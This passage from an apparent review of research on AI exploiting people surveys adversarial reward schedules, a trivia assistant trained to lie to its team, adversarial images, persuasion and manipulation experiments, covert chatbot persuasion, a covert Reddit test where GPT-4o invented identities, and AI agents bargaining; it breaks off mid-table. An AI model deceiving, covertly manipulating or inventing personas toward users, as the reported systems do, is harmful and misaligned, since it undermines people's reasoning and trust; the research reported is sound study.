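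An adversary loses most of its influence against a kind of player it was not trained on. One adversary was trained against a Q-learner, a simple algorithm that estimates each option's value from past rewards and favours the higher-valued one. It got the Q-learner to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but the model of people only 58.1 per cent of the time. The adversary trained on the model of people got the Q-learner to choose the target 55.2 per cent of the time.

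### Slips of attention and misplaced trust

The second game tests self-control. A person sees 350 shapes in quick succession and must press a key for the common shape but not for the rare one, which makes up a tenth of them. The adversary controls only when the rare shapes appear, and it gets no information about how the person responds. The researchers built the model from 770 people's data and tested the adversary on 139 others, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. Both averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people make more errors, but still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made people more careful.

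The third game involves trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tripled sum. An investor who sends 10 units would need a third of the 30 back to break even, which would leave both players with 20 for the round. If the trustee returns only 25 per cent, she gets back 7.5 units and loses 2.5.

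People played the investor, and the researchers built their model from the play of 232 people whose trustee made random repayments. They then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' earnings equal, and tested them on 209 and 155 people respectively. The greedy adversary earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fair adversary, and the fair one produced the smallest gap in earnings. The greedy adversary repaid generously at first, especially if the investor had sent little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Investment swindlers use the same tactic when they allow a small early withdrawal.

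Of the three games, only this one lets the adversary profit, so it comes closest to exploitation in the strict sense. But the adversary can gain without the investor losing, because the experimenter adds money. The investor can also avoid any loss by sending nothing and keeping all 200 units over the ten rounds.

### Schedules designed by people

The two-option game comes from a contest that tested whether mathematical models can steer people better than psychological intuition. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to submit reward schedules, again with 25 rewards for each option. Entrants fixed the schedule in advance in one track, while in the other a program could adapt it to each person's choices. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

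The adaptive winner was RaCaS, which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It uses no trained model of people. While a person keeps choosing the target, rewards arrive in a regular pattern, at first on every second choice, then on every third, fourth and fifth. If she tries the other option, the pattern stops until she commits to the target again. Most of the other option's rewards come on turns when the target is also rewarded, or at the very end. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of its designers, the idea came from colleagues who tried earlier schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic.

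The table compares these schedules with the trained adversary. The simulated results come from Dan and Loewenstein's announcement. CATIE is a model of human choice that includes habits such as following trends and repeating earlier choices.

| Schedule | Tested on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, simple intuition | Simulated Q-learner | 55% |
| Fixed, optimised for a Q-learner | Simulated Q-learner | 64% |
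| Adaptive, optimised for a Q-learner | Simulated Q-learner | 70% |
| Adaptive, optimised for CATIE | Simulated Q-learner | 52% |
| Fixed, best entry by the designers of RaCaS | People | about 64% |
| Adaptive, RaCaS | People | 69.8% |
| Adaptive, adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues | People | 70% |

Two doctoral students relying on intuition thus did as well as a machine trained on hundreds of people, although nobody has tested the two methods side by side. A mathematical model did somewhat better in the fixed track, where the winning schedule used CATIE and beat those based on Q-learning or intuition, according to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025). But the RaCaS designers' best fixed schedule, which also came from intuition, was not significantly worse.

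RaCaS and the trained adversary may have scored similarly because people can't be pushed much beyond 70 per cent in this game, or because both methods were crude. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think a better version of RaCaS could push people further, because several of their design decisions were arbitrary and could be optimised. People also varied a good deal. The average score was 1.16 standard deviations above an even split, so if the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about one person in eight chose the target less than half the time.

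Under RaCaS, players collected about 25 rewards each, roughly what they would have got by choosing at random, while people under the other schedules collected about 29 or 30. RaCaS eliminated what people normally gain by learning, but this cost each player only four or five cents.

### An assistant that turns on its team

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, studied an adversary that people could learn to distrust. They put 75 students into teams of three, gave each team an AI assistant, and had the teams play 25 rounds of trivia. In each round, the students answered individually, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team's score for the round was the number of points it had given to members who answered correctly, including the assistant.

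For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time. For the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score and chose in each round whether to lie. When it lied, it backed the answer of the member with the best record so far, if that answer was wrong. It had to limit its lies because each one the team discovered reduced its influence.

The researchers compared two versions. One predicted the team's trust with a simple psychological formula that counts successes and failures, and the other used a neural network fitted to data from teams. The network predicted trust more accurately, and the version that used it lowered scores significantly more (p < 0.05). Scores fell significantly in the 13 teams that faced the network version (p < 0.01), but the fall in the 12 teams that faced the formula version was not significant (p = 0.12).

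No team kept an honest assistant for all 25 rounds, so tiredness may explain part of the fall. It is less likely to explain the difference between the two versions, which attacked in the same rounds. That difference is some evidence that an adversary with a better model of people does more harm, even when it can take the same actions. But the versions also differed in their exact goals and in how far ahead they planned, so the better model may not be the only cause.

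Teams facing the network defended themselves by giving fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers, though Musaffar and colleagues judge that the distrust came too late to prevent significant harm. The teams did not learn to give more weight to their best member. When the researchers gave several language models the same records and chat logs and asked them to assign the points, the attack significantly lowered every model's score. DeepSeek-R1, which outscored the human teams overall, was among the models whose scores fell most.

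### Images altered to mislead viewers

Experiments on vision show most clearly why a good model matters. A small, calculated change to a photograph can make a neural network classify an elephant as a clock with high confidence, while a person sees only a slightly grainy elephant. Researchers have tested whether such changes also influence people.

Image changes designed to mislead neural networks also influence people, but only slightly when the changes are subtle. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, of an omelette for example, and asked which looked more like a cat. There was no time limit. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, viewers picked the same version as the networks about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance.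 In one of these experiments, with the smallest changes (2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255), viewers picked that version 52 per cent of the time, while a network not used to design the changes picked it 85.3 per cent of the time. People still rarely misidentified an altered picture when they saw it alone.

Images altered with a different kind of network had much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) designed the changes with networks that had been trained on altered images to resist them. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest changes tested, about 90 per cent of answers did not name the original animal. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people named it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Changes of the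 same overall size had little effect when they were designed with an ordinary network, and blending in a real picture of the new animal worked no better.

These changes, at about 8 per cent of the brightness range for a typical pixel value, were larger than those of Veerabadran and colleagues. Viewers may partly have been reporting faint animal features that the changes had added. Even so, earlier researchers had searched this range with ordinary networks and concluded that human vision was stable there. Those networks were poor at finding the changes that affect people, and a poker program can look safe for a similar reason when it is tested against an exploiter limited to too few bet sizes.

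In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each choice matched only one network in the pair, so the average score had to be 50 per cent, but none of the four networks predicted people's choices noticeably better than the others. Another 17 networks, which were not used to make the images, matched people's answers 67.3 per cent of the time. People matched one another 81.3 per cent of the time, so better guides to human choices than these networks are probably possible.

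A model can also be fitted to one person. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected about 475 judgements of ambiguous handwritten digits from each of 246 people. Training a network on the whole group's answers raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and training it further on one person's answers added about 5 more. The researchers used pairs of these personal models to make digits that the two people would read differently, and succeeded significantly more often than a random baseline. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from other people's answers, so for simple judgements like these, an exploiter may need little data about its target.

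### Low stakes, full control and simple adversaries

These experiments could make people look easier to steer than they are in ordinary life. Players in the two-option game received 40 cents for taking part and a cent for each reward, so they had little reason to check whether they were missing anything. They weren't told that the rewards followed a plan, and they had only 100 choices in which to find out. The trivia teams' growing distrust suggests that longer contact might have helped the players, but it would also have given the adversary more data.

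The adversary's control over what people saw probably matters more. Outside the laboratory, people can usually ask someone else or check another source, although swindlers who run fake trading platforms have similar control, at least over the evidence about the investment. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, which found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for unpublished failures. RaCaS's effect was 1.16 standard deviations. The difference may be partly because RaCaS responds to each choice, whereas most nudges are the same for everyone.

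The adversaries were very simple by present standards. The recurrent networks that stood in for people had only 10, 8 and 3 units in the three games, according to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues. Researchers have since built richer models of how people learn from rewards, such as those in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026), but nobody in the studies described here used one to train an adversary.

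The adversaries in the three games also couldn't speak. They could influence people only through rewards, repayments and the timing of shapes, whereas a chatbot can give reasons and answer doubts. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people facing emotional decisions shifted towards a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases after talking to a manipulative chatbot, compared with 12.8 per cent after a neutral one.

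## Persuasion: AI against expert humans, in the laboratory and in daily use

Persuasion is exploitation only when the persuader gains at someone's expense through a systematic flaw in how that person makes decisions. A chatbot may instead change someone's mind by telling her something true that she is glad to learn.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) similarly distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that people can examine, from manipulation, which gets around their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In their view, manipulation always does some harm because it undermines a person's own deliberation. Whether the person also ends up worse off depends on whether the manipulation works and on what she then believes or does.

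Most experiments on persuasion can't measure such a loss. If a conversation moves someone's view of a tax policy by ten points on a scale, nobody can say whether she has lost anything. The experiments measure how far a persuader can move people, an ability an exploiter would need.

That ability works for false claims as well as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. They told the model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against, and they came away trusting AI more.

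### AI against laypeople, canvassers and debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much she agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers assigned the persuader at random and did not tell her whether it was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between the two groups.

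The human persuaders came from four groups. The laypeople were 132 workers from an online survey site. The tournament winners were 87 top performers from a four-round persuasion contest with 1,154 entrants. Nineteen professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best persuader in each group except the laypeople won £1,000.

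| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people by about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

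Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The largest estimated effect among the 275 persuaders was 9.9 points.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have said at any moment in those conversations.

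After the coaching, the debaters wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more factual claims. They moved people by 9.7 points, the best result of any human group, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The AI moved people by about 13.8 points in this experiment, still 4.1 points more than the coached debaters.

In the first experiment, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made one version of the AI write about as little as a debater and wait about as long before replying, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

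The AI's lead therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say in the time available. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation, against 37 for the unrestricted one. People rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less, but they felt only 7 points less understood. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI in the first two experiments, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect.

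The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The coaching figures imply that the debaters went from about three claims a conversation to between four and five, and then did as well as an AI that made 12. The debaters were therefore more persuasive per claim than the AI. Like the fast trading firms in London, the AI seems to win more by speed than by better judgement.

One finding does seem to reveal a flaw that an exploiter could use. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as strongly associated with changes of mind as true ones. A persuader willing to invent facts can therefore make more factual claims without losing much credibility, at least in a 15-minute conversation in which nobody checks them.

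### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each person received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

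People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than a control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

The experiment is useful here because it randomly assigned people from the same population to persuaders of different strength and measured the result in money, although a donation is not a loss in the relevant sense if the donor is content with it. The poker and Go results lack such a comparison for human targets. The stronger persuader raised about three times as much, but nobody could give more than £1. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may be poor evidence about larger ones.

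The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. A persuader who wants someone to hold a belief for years would therefore have to keep returning, but fading does not protect anyone from a persuader who needs only one decision, such as a bank transfer.

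### Does the effect jump or climb steadily?

When the persuaders are ranked by skill, the effect seems to jump at the last step. It rises by 5 points across the whole human range, from the average layperson to the coached debaters, and by another 4 from the coached debaters to the AI.

However, the experiments have no separate measure of skill, so the groups are ranked only by their results. Ranking them by experience would give a different order, since the canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners, who were survey workers with 13 practice conversations each. The number of claims is a better scale because the researchers counted it independently. On that scale, the effect rises steadily with diminishing returns, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds about as much as going from 20 to 40. The AI appears to be far ahead because no human can type 37 claims in 15 minutes.

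AI can't become much more persuasive just by saying more. Six messages of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, which take an average adult about seven minutes to read. That is already half the conversation, so reading twice as much would fill all of it. To move people much further in one sitting, an AI would need better arguments, and the experiments give no sign yet that its individual arguments are better than a good debater's.

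### Model size, training and accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, reports an earlier set of experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The results give a second curve, which relates persuasion to model size, measured by the computing power used in initial training. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 points to the average effect. The researchers estimate that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the leading models of the time would move people by 13.8 points instead of 10.6.

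That increase is slow and steady, and other differences between models easily outweighed it. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equal in size but released seven months apart, differed by about 3 points in one comparison and 3.5 in another, more than the estimated gain from 100 times the computing power. The newer version also beat xAI's Grok 3, which used an estimated 12 times as much computing power. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

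Training a model specifically to persuade can be worth more than making it larger. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used this method:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade someone, and recorded how far each person's view moved.
2. They trained a second model to predict from the conversation so far how persuasive a given reply would be.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model chose the one it predicted would work best.

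This added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models, which had moved people by 7.3 points without it. It added only 0.6 points to models that their developers had already trained extensively, perhaps because their 12 drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 2.3 points further than one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions by up to 27 per cent.

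Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. Accuracy could fall without anyone rewarding the models for lying, because the second model scored replies by how persuasive they would be. If false claims persuade people as well as true ones, such a score does not filter out the false ones.

The researchers gave some models the person's initial view and her reasons for it, and in some versions also her age, gender and politics. This added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. The small gain is surprising because a Go program's adversary lost nearly all its power against a program it had not trained on. People may be more alike than Go programs are, as the experiment with handwritten digits also suggested.

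This is only partly reassuring. A swindler learns much more about someone in three months than a few background facts, and a chatbot could learn much more from years of its user's messages. Picking the best of a dozen drafts for each reply is also weak training compared with the Go adversary's million games.

### Do manipulative tactics work better than facts?

Facts and evidence dominate these results, but the researchers mostly told the models to use them. Akbulut and colleagues also tested models instructed to manipulate people. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements, and each task was designed so that one option could be promoted over another.

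About a third of the people read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. For half of them, its instructions were to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. For the other half, its instructions were to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation. Afterwards, people could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or staking a small bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen.

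In the conversations about policy, 30.3 per cent of replies from the model with manipulative instructions contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent from the model without them. Yet the study detected no difference in how well the two versions changed people's views, and both did better than the cards. In the investment task, both versions also made people more likely to switch funds and to stake their bonus, and manipulative instructions helped only to strengthen views people already held. In the health task, the version with manipulative instructions changed more people's minds than the version without them, which was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

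The investment task is the closest of these to a real swindle, because an adviser with a hidden aim led people to risk money they believed they could lose. The funds were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

The weak results for manipulation may mean that people recognise a clumsy attempt. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are only correlations, since the model selected when to use each tactic. The study looked for only eight tactics, so it may have missed more effective ones.

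Test results from one country also may not hold in another. Of 24 comparisons between Indian participants and those in Britain or America, 22 showed a significant difference. Americans and Britons differed much less from each other.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers chose a subject and paid people to discuss it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

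| Condition | Shift (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. If the three groups were about equal in size, two standard errors on the difference between any two of them are about 0.09 standard deviations, before adjusting for people's earlier views. The covert effect may therefore be zero, but the open one is far too large to be due to chance.

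Kalla's explanation is that a chatbot can't force its users into an argument. Survey experiments measure what happens once someone has agreed to argue, so they probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies.

The result is weaker evidence about how well covert arguments work when people hear them. The chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, and most people have little reason to discuss economic policy with an assistant. It would get a chance to influence what they buy or how they invest much sooner, because many people ask about those things unprompted. A more aggressive chatbot could also steer conversations towards its subject, but users might notice and switch to another.

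Even a tiny effect could matter to someone who controls a widely used chatbot. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. If the 1-point shift is real, it would change the answers of a million people in every hundred million. No individual would lose much, and few would have reason to suspect they had been influenced.

### Why there is so little sign of AI persuasion in public life

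Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no evidence of them and concludes that success in experiments does not carry over to the real world. Linch reaches a similar view, though with less confidence. He estimates that AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and capturing attention as well as winning arguments. He gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments.

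The American midterm elections of November 2026 are consistent with this. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, mostly on the Republican side, and the Democrats won easily. Covert foreign campaigns had trouble finding an audience. Three groups of China-linked accounts on the social network X drew most of their attention from one another, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. But an election is a poor experiment, because nobody knows what the result would have been without the advertisements. The advertisements were also not conversations, and researchers can examine only the covert campaigns that somebody detected.

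Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks it is much harder to get someone's attention than to persuade her. For example, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm's AI agents sent over 3 million text messages before the midterms, which led to about 35,000 conversations, a response rate of about 1.2 per cent.

If each text went to a different voter, and each conversation moved the voter by 13 points, as in the laboratory, the average shift among everyone texted would be 0.15 points. A persuader twice as persuasive in conversation would raise it to 0.3 points. One that was no more persuasive in conversation but could get a tenth of the recipients to reply would raise it to 1.3 points.

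The need to reach people also keeps AI's cost savings modest. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI conversations cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. These figures include the cost of reaching people, which remains even when the conversation itself costs almost nothing.

Rival messages are another obstacle to persuasion. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), experiments during election campaigns found that conversations with a chatbot moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, but moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about both candidates. A month after similar conversations, about a third of the effect remained in the United States and half in Britain.

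Slow adoption also explains some of the gap. Katie Harbath, a political technology consultant, told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting with AI conversations, and spending on AI-generated political advertisements was only about $50,000 in 2024. But slow adoption gives little reason to expect the gap to last, because adoption can be quick.

One field test went very differently. Researchers from the University of Zurich had GPT-4o post covertly on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users in changing minds. The same model had reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had people rate arguments it wrote for similar posts. The model invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. *How Far Did They Go?*, a paper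 on the model's tactics, describes the experiment as discontinued.

People had come to this forum looking for arguments, so the model did not have to win their attention, and it was free to lie. Its success there suggests that leaving the laboratory does not by itself make AI persuasion fail. The low response to campaign texts and the small effect of Kalla's covert chatbot both fit the view that the main difficulty is getting people to engage.

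### Which obstacles would stop a more capable persuader?

Getting attention is a skill, so a more capable persuader might do better at it. It could write an opening message that more people answer, or work out when someone is likely to be lonely or worried about money. An AI system that already serves as someone's assistant would have that person's attention every day. But people have limited time, so if all campaigns had equally capable AI, they would compete for the same few hours, and the average message might achieve no more than it does now. That limit protects people much better from mass campaigns than from a single patient persuader, such as an investment swindler, who has a particular target.

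People can resist any persuader by leaving the conversation, if they have a reason to leave. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could stop after two exchanges, but a typical conversation lasted six. They had little reason to distrust their partner, and hearing false claims did not give them one.

Warnings may give people a reason to resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were harder to persuade when the chatbot's persuasive purpose was disclosed, in one version along with the chatbot's exact instructions. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as written by AI does not make it less persuasive. People seem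 to need to know the persuader's purpose, not just that it is a machine. An adversary would hide its purpose, and others would have to discover it before they could disclose it.

Rival messages can undo the effects of persuasion if they arrive in time. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of an AI promoting a conspiracy theory. This protection depends on how capable the persuader is relative to its rivals as well as its target. A person who can consult an equally capable AI with no incentive to deceive her may be fairly safe even from arguments she could not have answered herself. She would be much less safe if the only capable advisers came from the same company as the persuader, or if the persuader could convince her not to consult anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds the most persuasive systems could choose which positions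 those systems argue for.

Developers can also restrict the persuading model directly. In the conspiracy experiments, an instruction to give only accurate information greatly reduced the model's ability to promote false theories, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote them. These restrictions could work on a very capable system as long as it followed them. They don't protect against someone who runs an openly available model without the instruction, or against an AI system that ignores its developers' instructions and pursues its own aims.

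## Bargaining between stronger and weaker AI agents

Someone who cannot match an AI's arguments could have her own AI argue for her. Large companies already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. If agents come to buy and sell for ordinary people too, some people will have weaker agents than others. Experiments on this kind of bargaining can isolate the effect of a capability gap well, because the experimenter can replace either agent while keeping everything else the same.

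Each side in a negotiation has a reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. For example, *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had language models haggle over a house that the buyer valued at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal, so they are bargaining over how to divide the $10,000 difference, called the surplus. A weaker agent that gets little of the surplus has still gained something for its owner, but one that accepts a price worse than its reservation price has done worse than if it had walked away.

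### Anthropic's secondhand market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how the surplus shifts when real people have unequal agents. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and the prices they had in mind. Their agents then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, with no further human involvement.

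Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one all-Opus version were carried out, and participants did not learn which version it was until they had filled in a survey. The agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

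Many items sold in more than one version of the experiment, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was $20.05, so the weaker model cost its user about 13 per cent of the price when selling and 12 per cent when buying. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The averages are imprecise, since their p-values (0.03 for sellers and 0.015 for buyers) imply that the true effects could be anywhere from well under a dollar to about $5.

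The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus, a difference of $5.55, or 30 per cent. But these averages cover different goods. For the same item, a Haiku buyer paid only $2.45 more than an Opus buyer, so more than half of the difference may come from what the agents traded.

Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on how often it sold or on the prices it got or paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

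### Users did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance.

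With only 28 people, though, the ranking is weak evidence that users can't tell the difference. It is consistent with anything from a slight preference for Haiku to about 80 per cent of people preferring Opus. People may also have cared more about what they got than about a couple of dollars. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and a discount would not have made that a good purchase.

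Still, the result matters for exit, because someone who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to change agents. The 69 people made 186 deals, or about 5.4 each, so a disadvantage of $2.50 a deal would add up to roughly $14 out of a $100 budget, spread across several deals where nobody would see it as a single loss.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading cheap goods with colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. It randomised which model each participant got but not who traded with whom, so Opus agents may have done better partly by finding better opportunities. The study compared only two models, so it measures the cost of one capability gap but not how that cost grows as the gap widens.

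### Larger models, and which side they are on

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of models. The researchers had nine language models bargain over 50 products, sampled from a set of 100 real products that included electronics, vehicles and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The researchers varied the buyer's budget from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price.

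Stronger models generally got better prices. To isolate the effect of size, Zhu and colleagues also tested six versions of one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and held out for higher prices as sellers, both against one another and against a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

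The seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5, the weakest bargainer, was the seller, changing the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. Against DeepSeek-R1, weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more than another DeepSeek-R1 would have, and weak sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less. The effect on profit can be much larger than the effect on price. A seller whose goods cost 80 per cent of the usual price would lose 70 per cent of his profit if the price fell by 14 per cent.

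Part of this asymmetry may come from the retail price, which both sides could see. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the discount was only about 6 per cent. A weak buyer who got no discount would therefore have paid only 6 or 7 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did, while a weak seller could have dropped its price to the wholesale cost. An advertised price protects a buyer with a weak agent as long as the agent refuses to pay more than that price.

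*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested a different kind of bargain, in which a seller and a buyer agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is likely to be high or low. The study paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
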